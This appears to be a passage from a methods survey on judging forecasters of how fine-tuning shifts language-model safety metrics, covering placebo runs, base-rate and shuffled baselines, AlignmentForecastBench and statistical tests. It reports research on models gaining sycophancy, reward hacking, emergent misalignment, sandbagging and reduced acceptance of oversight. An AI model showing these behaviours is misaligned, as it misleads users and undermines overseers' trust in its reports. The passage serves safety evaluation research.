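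The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from real data. Africa and Mani also used a separate reward model, a program trained to score answers, to choose the answers for fine-tuning. Sycophancy then fell in only 2 of 20 runs, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0004 against an even split. With greedy self-training on the same four models, it fell in 6 of 20 runs. Fisher's exact test comparing the two results gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.24. Sycophancy clearly tends to rise in these models, but there is only weak evidence that the reward model makes it rise more often than greedy self-training does.

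A forecaster may predict different directions for different metrics. Those predictions can be compared with a rule that predicts, for each metric, whichever direction was more common in the placebo runs. In these experiments, the rule predicts a fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, and a rise in sycophancy and spurious correlations. It would have been right in 65% of the 682 runs across all seven consistency methods, counting runs with no change as rises. A forecaster who also scored 65% would easily beat a coin flip but would have shown no insight into consistency training.

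Alternatively, the scorer can remove the shared drift by measuring each change from the placebo-trained model instead of the original, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with secure code. Suppose placebo training raises a metric by 5 points, and three datasets raise it by 9, 6 and 2. Relative to the placebo, the changes are +4, +1 and −3, so always predicting a rise is right for only two of the three datasets. Measurement error in the original model's score no longer matters, but any error in the placebo score now affects all three results. Averaging several placebo runs reduces that error.

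These two ways of scoring suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model needs to compare it with the original, while one who will fine-tune regardless and is only choosing the data needs to compare it with the placebo.

### Choosing the placebo

A placebo should match the treatment in everything except the ingredient under test. It should use the same number of examples in the same format, the same number of training steps, and text from the same source.

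In the SafeTune results, training on medical data reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by 23.8 points. The effect of the medical data itself seems to be a 21-point reduction if mathematics is the placebo, but a 16-point increase if general instructions are. Neither dataset is obviously the right comparison for medical conversations, so a researcher could get either sign by choosing the placebo after seeing the results. A better placebo would be conversations of similar length and layout on another subject.

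The amount of training also matters. Seth and colleagues train for one pass over each dataset, so a larger dataset means more updates to the model, and differences between domains may partly reflect the number of updates. When they test fine-tuning methods meant to protect refusals, they compare each run with an unprotected run of the same number of steps. This keeps a method from looking good merely because it trains the model less. Several methods barely beat the unprotected runs.

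Other settings should match for the same reason. Qi and colleagues found that, with the same training data, larger learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) generally made Llama-2 more harmful. They also used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) before and after training.

The source of the text can matter as much as its content. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, Africa and Mani replaced half of the model's own answers with answers from another model. The fall in reward hacking doubled when the other model was an unmodified model of the same size, and nearly disappeared when the other model had 70 billion parameters. A placebo that used answers from a different model would therefore mix the effect of consistency training with the effect of the source.

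Africa and Mani acknowledge that even greedy self-training differs from most of the consistency methods in more than how answers are selected. Those methods sample answers at a temperature of about 0.7, while greedy decoding has no randomness. A closer placebo is training on a single random answer per prompt, which involves no selection. When they trained one model this way, reward hacking fell almost as much as when they kept the most confident of four answers, and more than when they kept the most confident of 16.

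The ingredient that a placebo should leave out depends on the claim being tested. Greedy self-training is a placebo for the claim that selecting consistent answers changes behaviour. But if the claim is that training on a model's own answers changes behaviour, greedy self-training is the treatment, and the placebo would be training on answers written by people to the same prompts.

Every dataset has some effect, so it also helps to use several. Chen and colleagues similarly use six harmless datasets to set the floor for their labels.

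### The cost of placebo runs

One set of placebo runs can serve many forecasts about the same model, so the runs add little training time. Africa and Mani report that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes, so 20 placebo runs take under seven hours. Checking a forecaster's predictions on 200 datasets requires training on all 200, which takes about 67 hours, and the placebo runs add only a tenth to that. If the forecaster passes this check, developers can save training time by using its forecasts for further datasets instead of training on each one.

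Adding another safety metric requires no new training either, because researchers can run any number of tests on the same placebo models. A different base model does require new runs, and so does a substantially different training recipe. The effect of training on code varied so much between Seth and colleagues' models that a placebo measured on one would have been nearly useless for estimating the size of the change in another. Large models also take more compute to train. In Africa and Mani's experiments, training a 70-billion-parameter model took about three times as long on twice as many processors.

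If the shared placebo runs give too high a rate by chance, every forecaster tested against them will look worse than they should. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since a metric that falls in 14 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Extra placebo runs improve every comparison at once, so they are often a better use of computing time than extra runs of any single treatment.

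## Simple rules that use past results

Researchers who have fine-tuned models before have a record of which metrics usually rise and which datasets did damage, which tells them more than a single overall base rate. An informed baseline turns this record into a rule that anyone can apply without thinking about the particular case. For example, the rule might predict that sycophancy will rise because it rose in most earlier runs. A forecaster who can't beat the rule may know nothing beyond what is in the record.

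The simplest rule uses only how often each metric rose in past results. A rule with more information can predict the same change that other models showed after training on the same data, or predict the behavior that the data plainly trains. AlignmentForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions by Chen and colleagues, can be used to compare all these rules on the same cases.

### The benchmark and its seven baselines

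AlignmentForecastBench has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode emerge, according to the two-gate label described earlier.

Ten of the datasets each teach one failure mode in one field, such as sycophancy in business advice or invented statistics in medical answers. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that contained the fault but would not be flagged by an AI safety monitor. Six other datasets are harmless questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from two public collections of real training data, Dolci and UltraChat. Ten of these 16 contain between 10% and 50% faulty examples, and the other six have none added.

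For the test, they set aside the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. Every test case combines one of these models with one of these datasets, so a forecaster trained on the earlier results has seen neither. They carried out 27 of the 45 possible fine-tuning runs, which gave 426 test cases. The answer is "yes" in 95 of them (22%). The earlier results are 2,336 cases from 154 runs, with 12 weaker models and 20 other datasets. But both sets cover the same failure modes, so a rule can still use past results for each one.

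| Baseline | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | "Yes" every time |
| Always 0 | "No" every time |
| Always 0.5 | A 50% chance every time |
| Random guess | "Yes" or "no" by coin flip |
| Failure-mode majority vote | "Yes" if this failure mode emerged in most earlier cases |
| Base rate | The share of earlier cases in which this failure mode emerged |
| Reference-model majority vote | "Yes" if it emerged in most of the weaker models trained on the same dataset |

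Only the last three use past results. The main score for comparing them with the forecasters is the AUROC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% and 30% to two cases that turn out "yes", and 50%, 20% and 10% to three that turn out "no". The "yes" case has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs of a "yes" and a "no", so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A forecaster who gives every case the same number scores 0.5.

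### How often the metric rose before

The base rate rule uses no information about the dataset or the model, but it scores 0.713, well above the 0.5 one might expect from a forecaster without insight into the training.

An invented example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose one failure mode emerges in 6 of 10 test cases and another in 1 of 10, and the rule forecasts 60% for every case of the first and 10% for every case of the second. There are $7 \times 13 = 91$ ways to pair a case where the failure mode emerged (a "yes") with one where it didn't (a "no"). The rule ranks 54 of these pairs correctly, because the "yes" belongs to the common failure mode and the "no" to the rare one. It ranks 4 incorrectly and ties on the other 33, which gives an AUROC of 0.77 when ties count as half. The rule beats chance only because some pairs compare different failure modes. When Chen and colleagues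 compared only cases with the same failure mode, the rule scored exactly 0.500, since it gives all of them the same forecast.

This modest rule beat all 17 frontier models (the most capable models available) that were asked for a forecast without further help. Each model received a description of the failure mode with ten sample questions, 100 training examples, the labelling rule, and a description of the model to be trained. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.653. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

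The comparison isn't quite fair, because these models weren't given the rate at which each failure mode had emerged before. But it does show that their general knowledge was a poor substitute for those 16 percentages.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models in the test to forecast changes in their own behaviour, and these forecasts scored 0.448. The test models are weaker than the other forecasters and might be worse at forecasting anything, so this score does not show that models lack useful insight into their own training.

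Training a forecaster on past results didn't guarantee that it would beat the base rate either. Inkling, an open model, scored 0.553 before such training. After fine-tuning on over 3,000 earlier cases with their "yes" or "no" outcomes, it scored 0.682, still below the base rate's 0.713. The researchers also had Inkling write out its reasoning about each case, kept the reasoning only when it led to a reasonably accurate forecast, and trained another version on what they kept. That version scored only 0.542. Inkling rarely predicted emergence, so they kept reasoning for 87% of the "no" cases but only 34% of the "yes" cases. The low score may therefore reflect a shortage of "yes" examples rather than a problem with training on reasoning.

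A forecaster who beats the base rate has shown some knowledge of the datasets or the models, but that knowledge could be quite crude. Someone would probably beat the base rate knowing only that training on insecure code makes every model less safe and that training on harmless trivia doesn't make any model less safe.

### What other models did after the same training

If a dataset made six models more deceptive, it will probably do the same to a seventh. A rule that predicts the same outcome as before needs no theory of why the data has its effect, and it captures effects that nobody could have predicted by reading the data.

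Chen and colleagues gave three frontier models a table of results from weaker models trained on the same dataset. For each weaker model, the table listed the rate of misaligned answers before and after training, and whether the failure mode had emerged. With the table, the frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, slightly above that of the base rate rule. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement.

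The drawback is that someone has to train the weaker models. This makes sense if the candidate is a very large model and a small one costs a hundredth as much to train, but part of the reason for forecasting is to avoid training. If nobody has used a dataset yet, the rule has no results to copy, and the majority-vote version in the benchmark falls back on the base rate.

Copying past results captures a dataset's general effect on models. To improve on a rule that uses this information well, a forecaster needs to know how the new model differs from the earlier ones, for example that it will learn the facts in a dataset without adopting its tone. But the benchmark's versions may not use the information well. A majority vote ignores how much the weaker models changed, and the prompted models must set their own weight for each row of the table. A formula trained to weigh those rows would be a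 stronger baseline.

### What the data plainly says

People who read training data before using it usually expect more flattery if the examples show the assistant flattering people, and no harm if the examples look fine. This simple rule is a good start for the datasets that teach one failure mode. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on them, each dataset had its strongest effect on the failure mode it was designed to teach.

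But the same datasets induced other failure modes, which a literal reader would have missed. Some faults are also hard to see in the examples, because an answer that is merely less helpful than it could have been may have no sentence that is clearly wrong. In one test, a model searched 1,000 examples for faulty ones. A quarter of them showed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in coding, and the model found 2% of those. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and information from the researchers' own forecaster raised it to 21%.

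Data can also do harm when every example is good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on answers appropriate in their own setting, then tested in settings where the same behaviour is wrong. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Predicting no rise because each example looked good would have been wrong for every model on both topics.

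However, misalignment increased consistently across these experiments, so always predicting a rise would have been right. The experiments show that the literal reading can fail, but they would be a poor test of a forecaster who claims to do better. Such a test should also include harmless-looking data that really is harmless, so that the forecaster has to distinguish it from harmless-looking data that increases misalignment. Wang and colleagues designed their method, which uses a model's internal response to the data, for cases where the text contains no explicit warning.

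Beating the literal reading is closer to what most people mean by insight, because the forecaster has to anticipate how a behaviour will spread beyond the training examples. But forecasters could learn part of this from past results too. Once several narrow datasets have caused broad misalignment, they could apply another simple rule, "bad data makes everything worse".

### The four-signal forecaster

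Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that combines much of this information in one formula. It uses four numbers, all available before the new model is trained.

- $\alpha$ is the base rate of the failure mode in earlier cases.
- $\gamma$ is a score for how coherently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure mode. One AI system samples 100–200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100.
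- $B$ is the highest such score that the dataset gets for any failure mode, which stands for its general tendency to corrupt.
- $b$ is the rate at which the model gives misaligned answers before training.

They express each number in standard deviations from its average in the earlier cases. The forecast probability $p$ then follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha - 0.50\,\gamma + 2.40\,B - 0.19\,b$$

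When all four numbers are average, $p$ is 12%. If the failure mode's base rate is one standard deviation higher, $p$ is 27%. If both scores for the dataset are one standard deviation higher, it is 48%. (The negative weight on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that teaching a behaviour prevents it. $\gamma$ and $B$ nearly always rise and fall together, and the forecaster does just as well without $\gamma$.)

This forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801, with a standard error of about 0.027, and was right 69.7% of the time on the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. It beat every other method in the study, including both majority votes. Its AUROC was 0.301 above chance (0.5) but only 0.088 above the base rate rule. The base rate rule, which uses only how often each failure mode emerged in the past, therefore achieves more than two thirds of the forecaster's advantage over chance.

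The margin shrinks further if the baseline also uses $b$. A formula that uses only the base rate and the model's starting rate, without the data, scored 0.736. The next table compares these forecasters on all cases, and then only on cases that share a failure mode or a dataset. The four-signal forecaster scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801 because this version was trained on slightly fewer cases.

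| Forecaster | All cases | Same failure mode | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four signals | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

For a given dataset, past frequencies rank the failure modes about as well as the full forecaster, which reads the data. Reading the data helps when comparing cases with the same failure mode, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between datasets.

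The fair estimate of what reading the data adds within a failure mode is the increase from 0.700 to 0.792, which is worthwhile. Chen and colleagues credit all of the forecaster's success there to reading the data, but that can't be quite right, because the formula without the data already scores 0.700. The starting rate must account for that score, since the base rate is constant within a failure mode. Runs in which a failure mode emerged tended to start slightly lower, which the researchers consider largely mechanical, because the outcome is a gain over the starting rate.

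The past results are just as necessary. When the researchers removed the base rate and refitted the formula, the AUROC dropped to 0.655, below what the base rate achieves alone. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four numbers to combine as it liked, and it scored 0.785. A frontier model that does poorly by itself can evidently rank cases well when given the right summary of the data and past results.

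The forecaster's predictions vary little between models, because three of its four signals are the same whichever model is about to be trained, and the fourth has a small weight. It would give almost the same prediction for a model that is unaffected by bad training data as for one that learns all of it. The researchers accept this and describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

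### Shuffled baselines

A researcher who has already run the experiments can build a baseline by shuffling the real outcomes. Suppose training on three datasets produces these scores for harmful advice, from 0 to 100, when people ask the trained models about money or health.

| Trained on | Asked about money | Asked about health |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 60 | 20 |
| Dataset B | 50 | 10 |
| Dataset C | 40 | 0 |

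Shuffling within each column gives every dataset the outcome of a random dataset on the same topic. This keeps the effect of the test topic (advice about money is worse) but removes the effect of the training data. A forecaster who can't beat this shuffle hasn't shown any knowledge of the training data. Shuffling within each row keeps the fact that dataset A is the worst but removes the differences between topics.

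Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program used both shuffles to evaluate models that predict the results of their own fine-tuning. They gave a model a few examples from one field of advice, such as careers, and a question from another, such as finance. They trained it to answer the question as it would after fine-tuning on the first field. They had 100 fields, trained the model on 2,500 pairs of fields, and tested it on pairs with at least one field not used in training. A judge model rated how evil the predicted and real answers were, from 0 to 100, and the score was the typical gap between the two ratings.

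A model with half a billion parameters had larger gaps than either shuffle, partly because its predictions were at the wrong general level. On correlation, which ignores the level, it beat the shuffle that keeps the training field but not the one that keeps the test field. For this small model, the test field explained nearly everything, so the choice of training data hardly mattered and there was little to predict. A model with 4 billion parameters beat both shuffles and an untrained copy of itself that saw the same examples.

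The shuffling method affects how hard the baseline is to beat. In the table, the scores for money typically differ from their average of 50 by about 8 points, so always predicting 50 has a typical error of about 8. Copying the score of a randomly drawn dataset has a typical error of nearly 12, because the copied score also differs from the average. The researchers pooled individual answers before shuffling them, which probably avoids most of this extra error, since a large random sample of answers has a rating close to the average.

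A forecaster can beat both shuffles by knowing only the average for each dataset and the average for each topic. In the table, the overall average is 30. Dataset A adds 10, dataset C subtracts 10, money adds 20 and health subtracts 20. Adding these up gives every score exactly ($30 + 10 + 20 = 60$ for dataset A and money), so someone who knows the averages can predict the scores without understanding how a given dataset affects a given topic. This sum is therefore a stricter baseline than either shuffle.

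In the earlier cases of AlignmentForecastBench, the failure mode accounts for 8% of the variation in real outcomes, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The other 40% comes from how particular models respond to particular datasets and from noise in the labels. A forecaster who predicts those responses could do better than any sum of averages, but nobody knows how much of the 40% is noise.

The fellowship project measured the size of misbehaviour, but shuffling also works for predictions of direction. Suppose sycophancy rises in 40 of 50 runs and reward hacking falls in 40 of 50. A forecaster predicts "rise" for 45 of the sycophancy runs and "fall" for 45 of the reward hacking runs, and is right 78% of the time. If the outcomes are shuffled across all 100 runs, the expected hit rate is 50%. If they are shuffled only within each metric, it is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74%,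 so most of the forecaster's advantage over 50% came from knowing the usual direction of each metric.

The researchers don't claim that the 4-billion-parameter model can predict anything a person couldn't, because a person could also guess the pattern after seeing a few examples of bad advice leading to more bad advice. They tried to set up a test with surprising effects of training, but couldn't reproduce such effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

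### Predicting the next release

Past results can also come from earlier versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues applied their method of replaying old conversations to successive releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. This is easier than forecasting from training data because the new model already exists.

Their comparison with difficult prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, over three releases, which gives 27 changes. The replay method got the direction right for 20 of them and the difficult prompts for 16. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method got 12 right and the difficult prompts 7, which are the 92% and 54% mentioned earlier.

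The 54% score understates how well the difficult prompts predict. For three of the 13 changes, all about extremism, neither model gave an unsafe answer, so the prompts gave no prediction, which counts as wrong. Counting each of these as half right would raise the score to 65%. Always predicting an increase would have been right for 8 of the 13 changes (62%) and for 14 of all 27.

The rule that each misbehaviour will reverse its last change is a harder baseline to beat. Reversals are more likely because of regression to the mean and because developers presumably work hardest on whatever got worse. The rule needs one earlier change to predict from, so it can be tested on 18 changes across two releases.

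| | Changes by a factor of 1.5 or more (8) | All changes (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | 7 right | 13 right |
| Reversing the last change | 7 right | 11 right |
| Difficult prompts | 4 right | 12 right |

On the larger changes, a rule that uses only two old measurements does as well as replaying conversations with the new model. Hate, for example, went up, down and up again. The rule has an unfair advantage because it was chosen after the results were known, and eight cases are very few, so it might well fail on the next release. But it shows that a method much simpler than a simulated deployment can get 7 out of 8 right. A fair test would fix both methods before the next model comes out.

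Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with past results, though they predicted rates rather than directions. Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, they registered the hypothesis that the rates predicted by their replay method would be more accurate than the previous release's rates. The replay method did better on 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which makes the previous rates hard to beat. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method was more accurate on eight.

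They also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outside researchers could use without access to OpenAI's data. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. This is clearly better than chance (p = 0.0025), but about the same as the reversal rule's 61% on its 18 changes.

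## How many correct calls are enough

The replay method and the reversal rule each correctly predicted the direction of seven of the eight larger changes between releases. Random guessing would get at least seven right 3.5% of the time and at most one right equally often, so the two-sided p-value for each method is 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### Independent calls against 50%

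The table gives the smallest number of correct calls with a p-value below 0.05, assuming the calls are independent and a guesser has a 50% chance of getting each one right.

| Calls | Hits needed, two-sided | Hit rate (%) | Two-sided p-value | Hits needed, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.021 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 75 | 0.041 | 15 |
| 50 | 33 | 66 | 0.033 | 32 |
| 100 | 61 | 61 | 0.035 | 59 |

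Even five correct calls out of five fail the two-sided test, because guessing by coin flip would get all five right or all five wrong 6% of the time.

A confidence interval gives a range for the forecaster's true hit rate. If the measured hit rate over $n$ calls is $\hat{h}$, the 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate $h$ for which

$$|\hat{h} - h| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

For 15 hits in 20 calls, it runs from 53% to 89%. The forecaster may be barely better than a coin or very good.

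A simpler textbook interval uses $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$ under the square root. This gives ten hits in ten calls a standard error of zero, as if the forecaster could never be wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 data points, the simpler 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 72% to 100% for ten hits in ten calls.

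The Bayesian method starts from an assumption about which hit rates are likely and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 15 hits in 20 give a 98.7% probability that the true rate is above 50%. This probability depends on the starting assumption, so someone who expects most forecasters to have hit rates close to 50% would be less confident.

### How many calls to plan for

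The power of a test is the probability that a forecaster with real insight will pass it. Someone who is truly right 60% of the time gets 15 or more hits in 20 calls only 13% of the time, and 61 or more in 100 calls 46% of the time. For a power of 80% against a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the number of calls is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{h(1-h)}}{h - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True hit rate (%) | Calls needed |
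|---|---|
| 55 | 783 |
| 60 | 194 |
| 70 | 47 |
| 80 | 20 |

Failing to beat 50% on 20 calls is weak evidence against a forecaster, unless the claimed hit rate was 80% or more.

In this formula, $h$ is the rate at which calls match the measured directions, which noise pulls toward 50%. In the earlier example with true changes of 2 points and 200 prompts, a forecaster who was truly right 80% of the time scored about 61%. Detecting skill at a measured rate of 61% takes about 150 calls, compared with 20 at 80%. Since each new intervention requires a training run, improving the measurement is often cheaper than adding calls. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example with 198 test questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that the test detects 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. To detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, a test would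 need about 969 questions, even with no randomness in the answers.

A one-sided test also needs fewer calls, about 153 instead of 194, to detect a true hit rate of 60%. Researchers may use one if they decided before seeing the results to treat a score far below 50% the same as a score of 50%. Chen and colleagues could use one for their labels because they forecast only increases.

A forecaster's hit rate often doesn't meet that condition, as with a probe whose sign is arbitrary or GPT-4.1's 42% on pairs of research ideas. Researchers who choose the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the results have a false-positive rate of up to 10%, not 5%.

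### Testing against a rival rule

The test against 50% doesn't show whether a forecaster beats a simple rule such as always predicting "rise". If both have made calls on the same cases, only the cases where exactly one was right are evidence of which is better.

McNemar's test uses only the cases on which two predictors disagree. If they are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on any of these cases, so the binomial distribution with a probability of one half applies again. In the running example, Ada and the majority rule agree on her 85 "rise" calls and disagree on her 15 "fall" calls. She is right on 5 of those 15, and the rule is right on the other 10. Fifteen flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time, so p is 0.30, and her 75% is not clearly worse than the rule's 80%.

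Comparing the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 100 cases would waste information. The standard error of the 5-point difference would be 5.9 points instead of 3.8. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results of language models, uses the exact binomial calculation when there are fewer than 25 differing cases and an approximation otherwise:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

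Here $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of cases that each side wins. Ben differs from the majority rule on 45 cases, winning 20 and losing 25, so $\chi^2$ is $16/45$, or 0.36, and p is about 0.55. The Pesaran-Timmermann test showed that his calls are informative, but there is no evidence that he is right more often or less often than someone who always says "rise".

Ada would have had to be right in 12 of the 15 cases where she differed from the majority rule to show an advantage over it. A forecaster who seldom departs from the rule needs a long record to do so. Suppose someone departs from it on 15% of calls and is right in 60% of those cases, which makes them 3 points more accurate than the rule overall. They need about 194 such cases for 80% power, or about 1,300 calls in total.

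### Many tests and many forecasters

A researcher who runs many tests will get some low p-values by luck. Africa and Mani tested seven consistency methods on four kinds of misbehaviour, which makes 28 comparisons against an even split. If no method had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 76%.

They use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

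$$\frac{0.05}{28} \approx 0.00179$$

After the correction, at least 18 of 20 runs must agree in direction, whereas 15 were enough before. Seventeen give a p-value of 0.0026, which is too high, and 18 give 0.0004. Thirteen of the 28 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and six of them remain significant after the correction.

Holm's procedure is less strict but still limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here it keeps the same six, because the seventh p-value, 0.0059, is above its threshold of 0.05/22, or 0.0023. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it keeps. At 5%, it would keep 12 of the 28. It is a reasonable way to choose methods for further study, but a claim about a particular method needs the stricter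 threshold.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including unpublished ones. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published scores on a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. A ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. (Answers to individual questions were not available, and a paired test might have separated more of the models.)

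The same reasoning weakens Africa and Mani's evidence that selecting for consistency raises sycophancy more than greedy self-training does. They compared every method, and only one showed a significant difference (p = 0.042). Correcting for just the five methods that produce answers to train on would lower the significance threshold to 0.01.

Picking the best of many forecasters is also a form of multiple testing. Suppose 17 useless forecasters, as many as the frontier models in the work of Chen and colleagues, each make 100 calls by coin flip. The best of them will get about 59 right on average, and there is a 26% chance that at least one will get 61 or more. To keep that chance below 5%, the best has to reach 65. (This assumes that they guess independently. Similar models make similar mistakes, which lowers the bar somewhat.)

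A cleaner remedy is to choose the forecaster on one set of cases and score it on another. The two sets should differ in the way that past and future cases will differ. Chen and colleagues had a validation set of new datasets, but it contained only the weaker models. On that set, more flexible formulas reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the simple formula they used. On the stronger models in the test, the flexible formulas scored 0.74–0.77 and the simple one 0.79. They had chosen the simple formula by leaving out one weaker model at a time and checking which kind of formula predicted it best.

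Kaplan took a similar precaution with his measurements. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, self-interest and acceptance of oversight shifted most clearly, so he chose those two for the main experiments. He wrote new questions for them and reports results only from those questions. If he had reused the old questions, part of the measured shift might have been the chance variation that led him to choose those two behaviours.

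### Calls that are right or wrong together

All these thresholds assume that the calls are independent. But Chen and colleagues found that datasets that induce one failure mode usually induce many. A forecaster who misjudges a dataset may therefore be wrong about most of the 16 metrics for the model trained on it. Several metrics may also partly measure the same thing, such as how readily the model refuses.

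Suppose each training run contributes $m$ calls, the forecaster's true hit rate is $h$, and $r$ is the correlation between being right on one call and being right on another from the same run. The variance of the number of hits in a run is

$$m\,h(1-h)\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

The first part is the variance for independent calls. Dividing the number of calls by the factor in brackets, called the design effect, gives the effective number of calls. The 426 test cases in AlignmentForecastBench come from 27 runs, so $m$ is about 15.8. If $r$ is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 14.8 \times 0.3 \approx 5.4$, and the 426 cases provide about as much evidence as 78 independent ones.

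The values in the table depend strongly on $r$. The last column gives the hit rate that direction calls on a set of this size would need for a two-sided p-value below 0.05 when tested against 50%.

| Correlation $r$ | Effective number of calls | Hit rate needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 426 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 172 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 78 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 65 |
| 1 | 27 | 74 |

The 0.3 is an assumption, but test questions that share a text show similar correlations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88 and the implied correlation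 about 0.28. On a third test, with three or four questions per passage, the implied correlation was about 0.09. Kaplan cites a 2026 paper by Messing which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. A design effect of 5.4 would make ordinary standard errors 57% too small.

The value of $r$ also depends on the forecaster. It is zero if the forecaster tosses a separate coin for each metric, and it equals the correlation between the outcomes if the forecaster calls "rise" for every metric in a run.

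Runs can also be related to one another. The 27 runs use only nine datasets, six of which are versions of the UltraChat conversation collection with different amounts of added sycophancy or none. The four-signal forecaster reads each dataset once and uses that reading for every model, so a bad reading harms its forecasts in several runs. If $r$ were 0.3 between all cases that share a dataset, the effective number of calls would drop to about 29. The correlation is probably lower between different models than within a single run, so 29 is a pessimistic estimate.

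Repeating a recipe with several random seeds creates near-copies in the same way. When Africa and Mani selected training answers with an external reward model, emergent misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs (p = 0.041), but those runs were four models with five seeds each. If two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the 20 runs would count as about seven independent ones. All seven would then have to change in the same direction to give a significant result. The model probably matters, because across the five answer-producing methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions.

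Calls on more recipes, datasets and models therefore add more evidence about a forecaster than more seeds do.

### Resampling whole runs

Resampling whole runs accounts for the correlation, so nobody has to guess $r$. This is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data.

1. Draw 27 runs at random from the 27, allowing repeats, and keep all the cases from each run drawn.
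2. Compute the hit rate, or any other score, on the resulting set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the scores is the standard error.

Kaplan resamples whole test questions in the same way.

Chen and colleagues instead resample the 426 cases individually, which treats 16 metrics measured on one trained model as if they came from 16 separate models. This gives a standard error of about 0.027 for the forecaster's AUROC of 0.801. If the design effect were 5.4, the standard error would be about 0.063, though this figure is rough because the design effect is exact only for simple averages. The AUROC would still be nearly five standard errors above 0.5, so the claim that the forecaster beats chance looks safe.

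Its lead of 0.088 over the base rate rule is less certain. The error bar on one score isn't enough to judge that lead, because both forecasters are scored on the same cases. The lead needs its own standard error, which comes from computing both scores in every resample and taking the difference.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the grouping matters. Chen and colleagues tested each of the forecaster's four signals on the earlier cases. One signal, the model's rate of misaligned answers before training, had a p-value of 0.003 when they treated the cases as independent, but 0.086 when they allowed for some cases sharing a dataset. When they repeated the whole procedure with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

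They attribute this spread to differences in how models respond to datasets rather than to noise in the forecaster. But a developer with one new model and a few candidate datasets still faces this variation. When they pooled predictions from many splits, so that every case served as a test case, the AUROC was again 0.801. The average performance is therefore well supported, but performance on a particular new set could be quite different.

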